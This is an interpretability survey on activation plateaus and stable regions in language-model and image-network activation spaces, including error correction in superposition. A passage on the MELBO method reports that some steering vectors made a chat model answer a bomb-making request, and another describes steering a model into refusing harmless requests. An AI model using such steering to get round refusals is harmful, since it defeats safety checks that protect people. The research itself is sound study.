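If the output stays near its first value and later settles near a second one, it has to change quickly in between. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, measures this change along the line between two prompts' activations, $A$ and $B$, after the first layer at the last token. For each point on the line, the response is the distance from the original result:

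$$d(\alpha) = \|F_{p_A}(A) - F_{p_A}(A + \alpha(B - A))\|_2$$

As before, $F_{p_A}$ is the remaining layers of the model running on the first prompt, $p_A$. The researchers used 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and divided each distance by $d(1)$, so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1. A constant rate of change gives a straight line with slope 1. A maximum slope of 10 means the output changes at ten times that rate at its fastest point.

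One pair of prompts from Janiak and colleagues is "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the model's top prediction is "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", for which the top prediction is "a". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the curve for this pair is nearly flat at both ends, with a sharp jump between them. The gap between the logits of the two top predictions changes in a similar way, so the jump reflects a change in what the model predicts. The curve is almost straight for a second pair, "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". The researchers conclude that the first pair's activations lie in different stable regions and the second pair's lie in the same one.

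They then sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and repeated the measurement in three Qwen2 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion). In both families, the jumps were sharper in larger models. The curves were nearly straight with random weights and sharpened as training progressed. This sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B.

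A median curve could sharpen simply because the jumps of different pairs move to the same place. The researchers therefore also computed each pair's maximum slope, and the median of these slopes increased as well. Interpolating after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump near the middle.

Sharper curves could mean that boundaries get narrower, that new ones appear, or both. To find out, Janiak and colleagues mapped the plane through three real activations of OLMo-7B, colouring each point red, green or blue according to how close its output was to that of each activation. Before training, the colours blend into each other. After 2.75 trillion training tokens, the map shows solid patches with thin borders. Some maps suggest that regions split during training, so both processes may contribute. The maps need careful interpretation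 because each colour comes from running the points in a different prompt. Each map therefore overlays three functions, and a border in one colour need not exist in the others.

Stable regions also seem large. The MLPs of Qwen2 contain gates, whose signs roughly determine which hidden units are on. Between the two ends of a line in activation space, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, while the output usually jumped only once. A stable region therefore contains many of the small regions within which the network is nearly linear. This evidence is indirect, and nobody has counted the stable regions in a model or measured their volume.

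### Boundaries in other models

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, found the same kind of jump in GPT-2 Large between some pairs of prompts but not others. Jumps between real activations would mean little if they were just as common between artificial ones, so Finlayson and colleagues used artificial activations as a control. They drew circles through pairs of activations, ran the circles through several layers of the model, and looked for a barrier, a zone of high speed between two slow zones. Natural activations typically had a barrier between them, while artificial ones shared a single slow zone. Barrier height distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996 across the models.

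In these newer models, sensitivity can also be low around Gaussian vectors, but sharp boundaries appear mainly between activations that come from text. Together with the speeds at single points, this result means that the claim about sharp boundaries now has better support than the claim about low sensitivity.

Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not for Google's Gemma models, and they give no details. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B and five other models. They rotated activations in chosen directions and did not interpolate between two texts, so their results do not show whether Gemma has sharp boundaries between prompts.

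### Image networks and a formal definition

If plateaus come from features of language models in particular, image classifiers should lack them. Hiroshi Nonaka (2026), in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, plans to look for plateaus in ResNets and other image networks. The document is a proposal for an undergraduate thesis, so its main contribution so far is a definition. For a network $f$, an activation $a$ and a chosen radius $r$, it defines the plateau as

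$$P_r(a) = \text{the connected part of } \{x : \|f(x) - f(a)\| < r\} \text{ that contains } a.$$

The plateau consists of all points reachable from $a$ without the output ever moving by $r$ or more. Plateaus for a larger $r$ contain those for a smaller one, so researchers could draw them like contour lines on a map.

Every activation of a continuous network has a plateau by this definition, even if the network is untrained or linear. For $f(x) = 3x$ and $r = 0.3$, the plateau of any point extends 0.1 to either side. A plateau is therefore evidence of robustness only if it is large compared with the plateaus around other points, such as random activations, for the same $r$.

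An experiment in *APEX* (2026) added random noise to the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A typical picture of a horse kept its predicted label, while the label of an unusual one soon changed to classes such as "bird" or "airplane". This would fit a stable region with typical images near its centre and unusual ones near its edge. But the example involves only two images, and a label can stay the same while the class scores that determine it change a great deal.

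### Whether the regions match meanings

Janiak and colleagues interpret stable regions as semantic, meaning that similar prompts share a region and dissimilar prompts occupy different ones. In their workshop abstract, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), they write only that the regions "may correspond to semantic distinctions". Their evidence is six hand-written prompt pairs, three similar and three dissimilar, and a sorting of random pairs.

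The hand-written pairs do not separate meaning from prediction. One of the dissimilar pairs is "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and the same sentence ending in "him". The two differ little in meaning, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. One would therefore expect a jump between them even if regions depended only on the model's predictions. To separate meaning from prediction, a researcher would need prompts that differ in meaning but have the same likely continuations, as well as prompts that mean nearly the same thing but have different ones.

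A straight curve is also weak evidence that two activations share a region. Any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, so prompts with similar activations and similar outputs would produce straight curves even in a network without regions. Untrained networks also give straight curves, and Janiak and colleagues take those as a sign that the networks have no regions. The total distance $d(1)$ could help distinguish these cases, because inside a true plateau it should be small relative to the length of the step, but dividing by $d(1)$ removes this information. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. The researchers suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts, an explanation that again links the jumps to predictions.

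The sorting of random pairs, which Janiak and colleagues present as quantitative support for the semantic interpretation, fits a simpler explanation at least as well, namely that the regions correspond to individual tokens. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and those with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. One pair with a low slope consists of a line about someone striking up a tune called "Jockey to the" and a line about a furniture sale that "barely paid the", which have almost nothing in common except the final word. The experiment replaces only the activation at that word, after a single layer, when it probably still depends mostly on the word itself.

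The boundaries of stable regions also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced one word of a prompt with a mixture of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". When they asked Llama 3 8B whether the mixture was red, the answer passed smoothly from yes to no as the share of bananas increased. When they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer was yes throughout. When they asked for its most common colour, the model answered "red" for apples, "green" for intermediate mixtures and "yellow" for bananas. The same line through embedding space therefore has one transition, none or two, depending on the question, so a map of activation space for one prompt may not hold for another.

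Experiments that link boundaries to behaviour give better evidence that the boundaries are meaningful. Finlayson and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B Instruct along the contrastive direction between harmful and harmless requests, which is known to control whether the model refuses. They found two slow zones along this direction, one containing activations from refusals and the other containing activations from compliant answers. Pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal zone was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

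They found similar zones for English, Chinese and Greek, and the English zone covered a much wider range of angles than the other two. They then used these zones to switch a model from writing English to writing Chinese. Choosing the size of each push so that the activation landed in the Chinese zone produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than pushes of a fixed size.

Some boundaries therefore match distinctions that people recognise, and crossing them changes behaviour accordingly. But the researchers chose these directions because they separate two languages or two kinds of response, so the experiments cannot show how common such boundaries are. A fairer survey would sample boundaries between randomly chosen activations and have blind raters describe what the texts on each side have in common.

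## How layers build plateaus and boundaries

A sharp jump in the output could come from one layer that reacts abruptly or from many layers that each contribute a little. Shinkle and Heimersheim traced such jumps in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, to a gradual process in the MLPs. Studies of image classifiers describe a similar build-up of sensitivity near the borders between classes, but they measure several different quantities, some of which need not peak at a border.

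### Sharpening layer by layer

Shinkle and Heimersheim used pairs of texts that differ only in the last token. Like Janiak and colleagues, they interpolated between the two activations at that token in an early layer. Their intermediate vectors follow an arc rather than a straight line, because points halfway along a straight line can be unusually short. If $A$ and $B$ are the later activations for the two original texts and $x$ is the result for an intermediate vector, the relative distance is

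$$d(x) = \frac{\|x-A\|}{\|x-A\| + \|x-B\|}.$$

$d$ is 0 at the first text and 1 at the second. If $x$ moved from $A$ to $B along a straight line, $d$ would be the fraction of the way covered. $d$ depends only on the ratio of the distances from $x$ to $A$ and $B$, so two results can be far apart and still have the same $d$.

When the insertion layer was fixed, plateaus became flatter and the boundary steeper at each successive recording layer. When the recording layer was fixed at the last layer, inserting earlier gave a sharper boundary. Both results could depend on which layers the activation passes through rather than on how many. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore moved the insertion and recording points through the model together, keeping the number of layers between them constant. A larger gap gave sharper boundaries wherever the two points were. Early layers sharpened the boundary somewhat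 more than late ones, but plateaus formed even when the activation was inserted late in the model.

Results from newer models are consistent with this. Finlayson and colleagues found no significant difference between natural and artificial activations in how fast a single layer's output moves. The barriers between natural activations appeared over several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama.

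### How mild layers add up to a cliff

A simple function shows how gentle steps can produce a sharp boundary. Let every layer apply

$$g(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

to a number between 0 and 1. The function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are, and its slope never exceeds 1.5. A start of 0.3 goes to 0.216, 0.120, 0.040 and 0.005 over four layers, and by symmetry a start of 0.7 ends at 0.995. At 0.5, the slopes multiply, so after $n$ layers the slope is $1.5^n$. This is 5.1 after four layers and 58 after ten.

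After four layers, 80% of the total change occurs for starting values between 0.40 and 0.60. After ten layers, that range narrows to between 0.491 and 0.509, so the composed function has a sharp boundary even though no single layer does.

Layers can build a plateau even if some of them stretch a perturbation. Near a starting value of 0.3, the composed slope is 1.26 after one layer, 1.28 after two, 0.81 after three and 0.18 after four. The first two layers stretch small differences, and contraction begins only once the value has moved farther from 0.5. The Jacobian of one layer can therefore be a poor guide to whether an activation will end up on a plateau.

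This example illustrates the mechanism but does not model a trained network. All its layers are identical and have their steepest point in the same place. In a real network, slopes multiply like this only if successive layers stretch the same directions. Farid found that this alignment weakened during Pythia's training, but did not compare activations near boundaries with those on plateaus.

### MLPs, attention and LayerNorm

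To separate the effects of attention and the MLP, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze each in turn. In every layer, they replaced the attention block's output with its average over all the interpolation steps, so attention could no longer respond to the interpolation. The curves changed little. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

This result was not obvious in advance, because softmax attention can also produce plateaus. Its weights barely change while one token's score is far above the others. This effect evidently did not cause the plateaus in the GPT-2 Large cases examined. However, the test limits attention's role because only the last token changes, so attention cannot carry the change to other positions. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the text continues.

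Normalisation was another possible cause of the plateaus and boundaries. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which magnifies perturbations more when the activation is short, and activations get shorter near the boundaries. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the interpolation in a variant of GPT-2 Large by Baroni and colleagues that replaces LayerNorm with a linear operation. The curves were almost identical, with slightly less sharp boundaries. Plateaus can therefore exist without LayerNorm. But Baroni and colleagues made the variant by fine-tuning the original model, so it may have inherited plateaus that LayerNorm helped to form. A model trained from the start without LayerNorm would be a cleaner test.

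### What changes inside the MLPs

If the MLPs create the boundaries, they should be more sensitive there. Shinkle and Heimersheim computed the Frobenius norm of each MLP's Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at every interpolation step. The norm peaked at the boundary, where the activations also moved fastest. The peaks were broad in early layers and narrower in later ones. This narrowing is expected even if all layers are equally selective, because the early layers pull most of the intermediate activations towards one end or the other, leaving few near the boundary in later layers.

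They also counted how many neurons switched on or off at each step. GPT-2's MLPs use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output is positive exactly when its input is. The researchers called a neuron "on" if its output was positive, and divided the number of switches by the distance the MLP's input had moved. Without this division, a boundary would show more switches just because the activations take longer steps there. The number of switches per unit of distance still rose moderately at the boundary in most layers, and it did not rise for a pair of texts without plateaus.

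These results all come from one model and a few pairs of prompts. The freezing experiment is the strongest evidence because it changes the computation and removes the effect. The Jacobian and switch measurements only show what else happens at the same place.

### Linear regions

The switch count comes from the theory of piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks, which are linear as long as no unit switches. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is linear. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ linear regions, one for each pattern of active units.

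In a single layer, every unit switches along a flat surface, and $n$ such surfaces divide a plane into at most $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ regions. For 20 units, the maximum is 211. Montúfar and colleagues showed that depth allows many more because a layer can fold its input. Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value, $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which puts $x$ and $-x$ in the same place. If a unit in the next layer switches at $|x| = 0.3$, the network bends at both 0.3 and −0.3. Repeated folding copies later bends many times. For $L$ layers with $n$ units each and $n_0$ inputs, the largest possible number of regions is at least

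$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{n_0} \right\rfloor^{n_0(L-1)} \sum_{j=0}^{n_0} \binom{n}{j}.$$

With two inputs, two layers of 10 units can produce at least 25 × 56 = 1,400 regions. Four layers of 10 units can produce at least 875,000, while a single layer of 40 units can produce at most 821.

Well-chosen weights could achieve these figures, but a trained network may have far fewer regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied the size of the boundaries between regions instead of the maximum count. They showed that this size is closely tied to the biases of individual neurons and the scale of their gradients, which both change with training.

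Linear regions are also much smaller than the stable regions of language models, as the gate counts of Janiak and colleagues indicate. A single switch is rarely responsible for a jump in the output, because a ReLU network is continuous and a switch changes only its slope. Take

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(10x - 4.5) - \text{ReLU}(10x - 5.5).$$

This function is 0 up to $x = 0.45$, rises with slope 10, and stays at 1 from $x = 0.55$. Its two switches are at the edges of the cliff, and there are none between them, where the function is steep. The function $f(x) = 100x$ is even steeper and has no switches. A high density of switches shows that the slope changes often, but not that it is large. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured both the Jacobian and the switches, which avoids confusing how steep a function is with how often its slope changes.

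### Switches between classes

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed using linear regions to describe what networks represent. They call these regions polytopes, since flat surfaces bound them, and label each with a list of ones and zeros showing which units are on and off. Neighbouring polytopes differ in one unit, so the network usually treats them similarly. In GPT-2 small, grouping tokens by these labels alone produced recognisable clusters, including one of different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The pattern of active units therefore carries much of the information in the activation.

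If networks use switches to separate meanings, switches should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each pair of activations, they counted the units that switched between the two and divided that count by the distance between the activations. Density was slightly but significantly higher between classes, and the gap widened in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not show this pattern.

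They also scaled activations up and down, expecting an image's predicted class to change where switches were dense. This expectation held only in part. Switch density peaked about halfway between the activation and zero, even for directions of pure noise, and many class changes at large scales happened where switches were sparse. As the cliff example suggests, an activation can cross a class boundary along a long stretch of constant slope, without any switches.

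In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) counted how many neurons switched within small neighbourhoods around images. The count around training and test images typically rose until the network fitted its training data, and fell much later. To locate the switches, they mapped the linear regions exactly in planes through three training images. Late in training, the regions clustered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In one network trained on MNIST digits, two areas near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two areas of the same size away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. This agrees with Novak and colleagues, who found few switches near training images.

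Over the same period, the networks became more resistant to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to cause a mistake. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to the larger linear regions around the data. They don't know why the migration happens so late.

In a 12-layer GPT trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare, switches also moved away from the training points over time, most clearly in the deeper layers. However, the "always" in the paper's title is too strong, because batch normalisation, which standardises each unit over a batch of examples, pulls the switches towards the data. With batch normalisation, the image networks either did not become robust in this way or did so much later, and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet showed no migration. Most modern image classifiers use batch normalisation, so the result may not describe them well.

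### Stretching near decision boundaries

Counting switches does not measure how strongly a network stretches its input. Two common measures of stretching use the singular values of the Jacobian. The volume element is their product, the factor by which the network scales the volume of a tiny patch of input space. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent uses only the largest singular value. For the matrix with singular values 3 and 0.1 from the first section, the volume element is 0.3 and the exponent over one layer is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. So the matrix shrinks areas but stretches differences in its most sensitive direction.

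Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured the volume element of the map from the input to the hidden layers, which is the factor by which the map expands or shrinks a small volume around an input. They proved that in infinitely wide random networks with one hidden layer, this factor depends only on the length of the input vector, so any relation to classes has to come from training. After training, it peaked near the decision boundary, both in small networks that separated points in a plane and in networks that classified MNIST digits.

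They found the same in a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Because the network maps 3,072 inputs to 512 units in its final hidden layer, they multiplied only the nonzero singular values. Along a path from a picture of a car to a picture of a dog, the contrast between the boundary and the end points increased with depth, much as the boundaries in GPT-2 Large sharpen from layer to layer. The network also magnified areas near incorrect boundaries, but not the area between three correctly classified pictures of the same class.

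The pattern does not depend on labels. It also appeared around the boundaries of a classifier added to a network trained by Barlow Twins, a method that learns from unlabelled images. It was not clearly visible with SimCLR, another such method. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that SimCLR's normalisation makes ordinary distances between its activations misleading. Most of their evidence comes from blends of two or three images, which do not look like anything in the training data.

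Storm and colleagues used the Lyapunov exponent and found the ridges between classes described earlier. Deeper networks had sharper ridges, and the direction of greatest stretching ran straight across them. On MNIST, test images with higher exponents were more often misclassified. The total stretching on a ridge stopped growing once the networks were deep enough, unlike the slope in the toy example. Training only requires an output difference of about 1 between the closest points of opposite classes, so further stretching is unnecessary.

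The second singular value kept falling as these networks got deeper. With two inputs, the volume element is the product of the two singular values, so areas on a ridge must shrink with depth even though one direction remains strongly stretched. The volume element can still peak there because areas elsewhere can shrink even more. The second direction can behave differently in other networks. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) studied networks whose activations change continuously instead of layer by layer. In both of its examples, ridges of the largest exponent coincided with the decision boundary. The smallest exponent there was positive in one example and negative in the other, so one network stretched every direction at the boundary and the other compressed at least one.

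### When a ridge does not mark a boundary

A network can also have a decision boundary without a ridge. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) shows this for two equally common classes whose points form round Gaussian clouds of the same width. Let $r$ be the signed distance from the boundary. A classifier that minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, has the logit $\alpha r$, where $\alpha$ depends on how far apart the clouds are. The logit's sensitivity is therefore $\alpha$ everywhere. The predicted probability $p$ has sensitivity $\alpha p(1-p)$, which peaks at the boundary only because of the softmax. With $\alpha = 2$, this sensitivity is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.035 at a distance of 2.

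Training with squared error instead makes the logit level off on both sides, which produces a ridge even before a softmax is applied. Storm and colleagues used squared error to train their networks for points in a plane, which may have favoured the ridges they found.

With three classes, even the ridge in the probabilities can disappear. Panahi and colleagues proved for evenly spaced Gaussian classes that sensitivity has a local minimum at the boundary if the two leading classes each have a probability below about 0.38. They confirmed this in a small trained network. If many unlikely classes share the remaining probability, the threshold in their formula is about 0.28. Such cases are common in language models, where often no continuation is clearly the most likely, although the models' activations may not resemble evenly spaced Gaussian clouds.

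Even fewer guarantees hold for hidden layers, because they can be sensitive to changes that don't affect the output. Panahi and colleagues give the example of a hidden layer with two units, $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(2(x-1))$, where the classifier uses only the first. The layer's sensitivity is 1.01 at the boundary, $x = 0$, and 2.04 at $x = 1$, where the prediction doesn't change. In a small network trained with cross-entropy on two interlocking crescents of points, 19% of test points had higher hidden sensitivity than their nearest points on the boundary.

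The softmax cannot explain the boundaries in GPT-2 Large, since Shinkle and Heimersheim found them in the residual stream and the logits, which are computed before the softmax. The Frobenius norm of an MLP's Jacobian includes responses in every direction, whether or not later layers use them. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest measuring the response along the direction of interpolation instead, which would show more directly whether the MLPs are pushing the two texts' representations apart.

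## Sensitive directions and the error-correction hypothesis

Shinkle and Heimersheim's experiments show that MLPs produce plateaus, but not why a network would learn to produce them. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel proposed error correction as a possible reason. Features in superposition overlap, so every active feature causes small false readings of others. These errors can grow if later layers compute with them, so the network would benefit from suppressing small signals and passing on large ones. This would produce plateaus and make the network more sensitive to steps along its own feature directions than to other steps of the same length. Heimersheim and Mendel's evidence about directions weakened under better controls. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim devised a different test, which compares feature directions with mixtures of them.

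### Interference and a threshold that removes it

Suppose three features, A, B and C, have directions of length 1. A and B are perpendicular, and C has a dot product of 0.15 with A and 0.10 with B. If A and B are present with strength 1 and C is absent, the activation is A + B. Reading it along the three directions gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.25 for C. The 0.25 is interference, and because it is positive, an ordinary ReLU does not remove it. The difference of two shifted ReLUs does:

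$$g(r) = 5\,\text{ReLU}(r - 0.4) - 5\,\text{ReLU}(r - 0.6).$$

This function returns 0 for readings below 0.4 and 1 for readings above 0.6, so it turns 1, 1 and 0.25 into 1, 1 and 0.

It also creates a plateau. Adding 0.1 of C to the activation raises C's reading to 0.35 and changes the other two slightly, but the result is still 1, 1 and 0. Adding 0.5 of C raises its reading to 0.75, and C switches on.

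In a large network, many small overlaps add up to interference. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical interference on one reading at about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the number of active features and $d$ the number of dimensions. Thresholds therefore work well only if few features are active at once. With 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference is 0.07, so a threshold of 0.5 is seven standard deviations from zero and false alarms almost never happen. With 100 active features, the interference is 0.16, and about 14 out of 20,000 absent features would exceed the threshold.

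Given the same numbers, feature directions should be sensitive. A step of length 1 along a feature direction changes that feature's reading by 1, which is enough to cross the cut-off. A random step of length 1 changes a typical reading by only 0.016, and the most affected of 20,000 readings by about 0.06. If we ignore the interference already present, a random step would have to be about eight times as long to switch any feature on.

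### How errors build up over layers

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network could compute with such features as well as store them. The basic task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of binary features. A single ReLU can compute one AND, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. But a network with one neuron per pair would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

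Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron subtracts 1 from the sum of those features and applies a ReLU. The AND of features 1 and 2 is computed as the average output of all neurons connected to both. Suppose features 1 and 7 are active but feature 2 is not. A neuron connected to all three returns 1, although the AND of features 1 and 2 is 0. But few of the neurons connected to features 1 and 2 are also connected to 7, so the average stays close to 0. The network needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs of features, but every answer contains a small error, which the next layer receives.

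A rough calculation shows how quickly such errors can grow. Suppose each layer reads $m$ features and writes the readings, without any filtering, along a new set of random directions. If $v_\ell$ is the mean squared error of a reading at layer $\ell$, then

$$v_{\ell+1} \approx \frac{k}{d} + \frac{m}{d}\,v_\ell.$$

The term $k/d$ is the interference from the active features, and the other term comes from the errors in all $m$ readings. With 20 of 20,000 features active in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is 0.07 after one layer, 0.17 after two, 0.38 after three and 0.84 after four, which is almost as large as the signal. If each layer applies $g$ to its readings before writing them, the error stays at 0.07.

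Hänni and colleagues prove that a single MLP layer can reduce interference in this way for up to about $d^{1.5}$ features. A network of width $d$ that alternates layers that compute with layers that correct can imitate a logical circuit about $d^{1.5}$ wide, and the circuit's depth can be any polynomial in its width. For $d = 4{,}096$, $d^{1.5}$ is about 262,000 features, but this estimate ignores logarithmic factors that may be large.

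Sparsity again matters greatly. Li and colleagues calculated how many dimensions the stored vector needs for a layer of threshold units to compute every pairwise AND correctly. For 20,000 features and a threshold halfway between the two answers, their formula gives about 3,800 dimensions if 20 features are active and about 22,400 if 100 are.

The theorem of Hänni and colleagues shows that error correction is enough to make deep computation in superposition possible. It does not show that every network computing in superposition must correct errors, although later papers often cite it for that claim. Adler and Shavit point out in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) that the theorem provides no lower bounds. The theorem also assumes that each feature is either on or off, and rarely on. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 "weak evidence" for error correction.

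Experiments with small trained networks have not settled whether networks learn to compute in superposition. One toy model appears to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that its advantage came from an unintended mixing of inputs in the training targets and vanished when they removed the mixing. However, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for training that minimises the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. The fourth power penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, which favours approximating all the functions over computing half of them well.

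### Finding directions by maximising the response

If networks respond most to their own features, one could look for features by searching for sensitive directions. A method called MELBO (mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors) does this without labelled examples. It adds a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjusts it to change a later layer as much as possible. In the simplest version, the search solves

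$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R}\ \sum_t \left\| z_t(\theta) - z_t(0) \right\|^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the later activation at token $t$. The researcher fixes the length $R$ in advance. Different random starting values lead to different vectors, and a further constraint can force each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

In the original experiments, very short vectors did little and very long ones produced gibberish. Some vectors of intermediate length changed the model's behaviour while leaving its text fluent, and a few made a chat model answer a bomb-making request. Random vectors of the same length mostly changed only the wording.

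For very small $R$, the later activation changes by $J_t\theta$, where $J_t$ is the Jacobian, so the search would return the direction that the Jacobians stretch most. In an early test on a small Qwen model, the leading directions of this kind had no interesting effect, regardless of their length. This fits with plateaus, where the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to what happens beyond the boundary.

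MELBO alone cannot test the error-correction hypothesis, because it selects directions for their sensitivity. Every network has some directions more sensitive than others, whether or not it performs error correction.

### The plateau-breaking angle

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore ask whether candidate features are more sensitive than mixtures of those features. They call this property feature-specific error correction. Using the rotations and thresholds described earlier, they define the plateau-breaking angle as the smallest rotation at which the median response crosses the threshold. A smaller angle means a more sensitive direction.

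To mix two directions, they first remove the part of each that lies along the base activation, and then make the two perpendicular to each other. Call the results $d_1$ and $d_2$, both with length 1. The mixture is

$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; d_1 + \sin\varphi\; d_2,$$

so $\varphi = 0°$ gives $d_1$, 90° gives $d_2$ and 45° gives an equal mixture. They use only pairs whose original directions have a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them.

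Their main example uses the contrastive directions for wealth and gender at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B. They rotated activations towards poverty, the feminine end of the gender direction, or both, and let the model continue "The other day I met someone who". The continuations described, respectively, a man with no money for food, a woman wearing earrings and a homeless woman. The mixture therefore has a recognisable meaning, but this does not prove that the model uses either direction as a feature.

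The angle at which a plateau ends also seems to match the angle at which behaviour changes. In a comment on related experiments, Ferreira da Silva reports that rotating Qwen3 activations from English towards Mandarin began to change the text at about the angle where the response began to rise. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80%, at a rotation of about 20 degrees.

### The response model and its exponent

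Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the response to a displacement $v$ by

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\, |f_i \cdot v|^p\Big).$$

The $f_i$ are the directions to which the network responds, each weight $w_i$ measures how sensitive it is to $f_i$, and the function $F$ maps the sum to a response. The exponent $p$ determines how much more strongly the network responds to a step concentrated on one direction than to a step spread across several.

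Rotating an activation of norm $\|x\|$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards $d(\varphi)$ moves it by $\|x\|\sin\alpha\cos\varphi$ along $d_1$ and $\|x\|\sin\alpha\sin\varphi$ along $d_2$. Suppose no other direction matters. The plateau then breaks when

$$\|x\|^p \sin^p\alpha\,\left(w_1\cos^p\varphi + w_2\sin^p\varphi\right)$$

reaches a fixed value. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles for $d_1$ and $d_2$ alone, they determine the two weights, and substituting them gives

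$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

This is the equation of a superellipse. With both axes scaled to length 1, it is a circle at $p = 2$ and approaches a square as $p$ grows. The scaling removes any difference in sensitivity between $d_1$ and $d_2$, so $p$ reflects only how sensitivity to their mixtures compares with sensitivity to each direction alone.

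For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation simplifies to

$$\sin\alpha = 2^{\frac12 - \frac1p}\,\sin\alpha_1.$$

The table shows how much farther such a mixture must rotate the activation.

| Exponent $p$ | Increase in the sine for an equal mixture | Plateau-breaking angle, if each direction alone needs 40° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 40.0° |
| 2.4 | 6% | 42.9° |
| 3 | 12% | 46.2° |
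| infinite | 41% | 65.4° |

An infinite exponent corresponds to a separate threshold for each feature, as in the example with A, B and C. The mixture then has to be long enough for one of its two components to cross a threshold alone. For wealth and gender, the fitted exponent was 2.40, and the measured points deviated from the curve by 1.2% on average.

The fit could underestimate the exponent because the formula ignores all features other than the two under test. Each of the others overlaps only slightly with the mixture, but there may be thousands of them. In a network with 4,096 dimensions, 20,000 equally weighted features in random directions and a true exponent of 2.4, the other features would contribute about as much to the sum as the tested feature does. The fitted exponent would then be about 2.2.

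### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

At $p = 2$, the sum inside $F$ equals $v^\top A v$, where $A = \sum_i w_i f_i f_i^\top$ is a symmetric matrix. $A$ has only as many perpendicular eigenvectors as the space has dimensions, however many features go into the sum. Among steps of equal length, the response peaks only along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, because turning towards it from any eigenvector with a smaller eigenvalue increases the response. Such a network therefore cannot respond more strongly to each of thousands of separate features than to the directions around it.

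The three features from the first section, 120 degrees apart in a plane, show how completely they can disappear. If they have equal weights and $v$ has length 1 and points at an angle $\theta$, the sum is

$$\cos^2\theta + \cos^2(\theta - 120°) + \cos^2(\theta + 120°) = 1.5$$

for every $\theta$. The response is the same in all directions, so no perturbation test could reveal where the features are.

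The problem remains even without superposition. If two perpendicular features have weights of 4 and 1, an equal mixture of them has a weight of 2.5, so it is more sensitive than the weaker feature. The network therefore cannot suppress the mixture while responding to both features.

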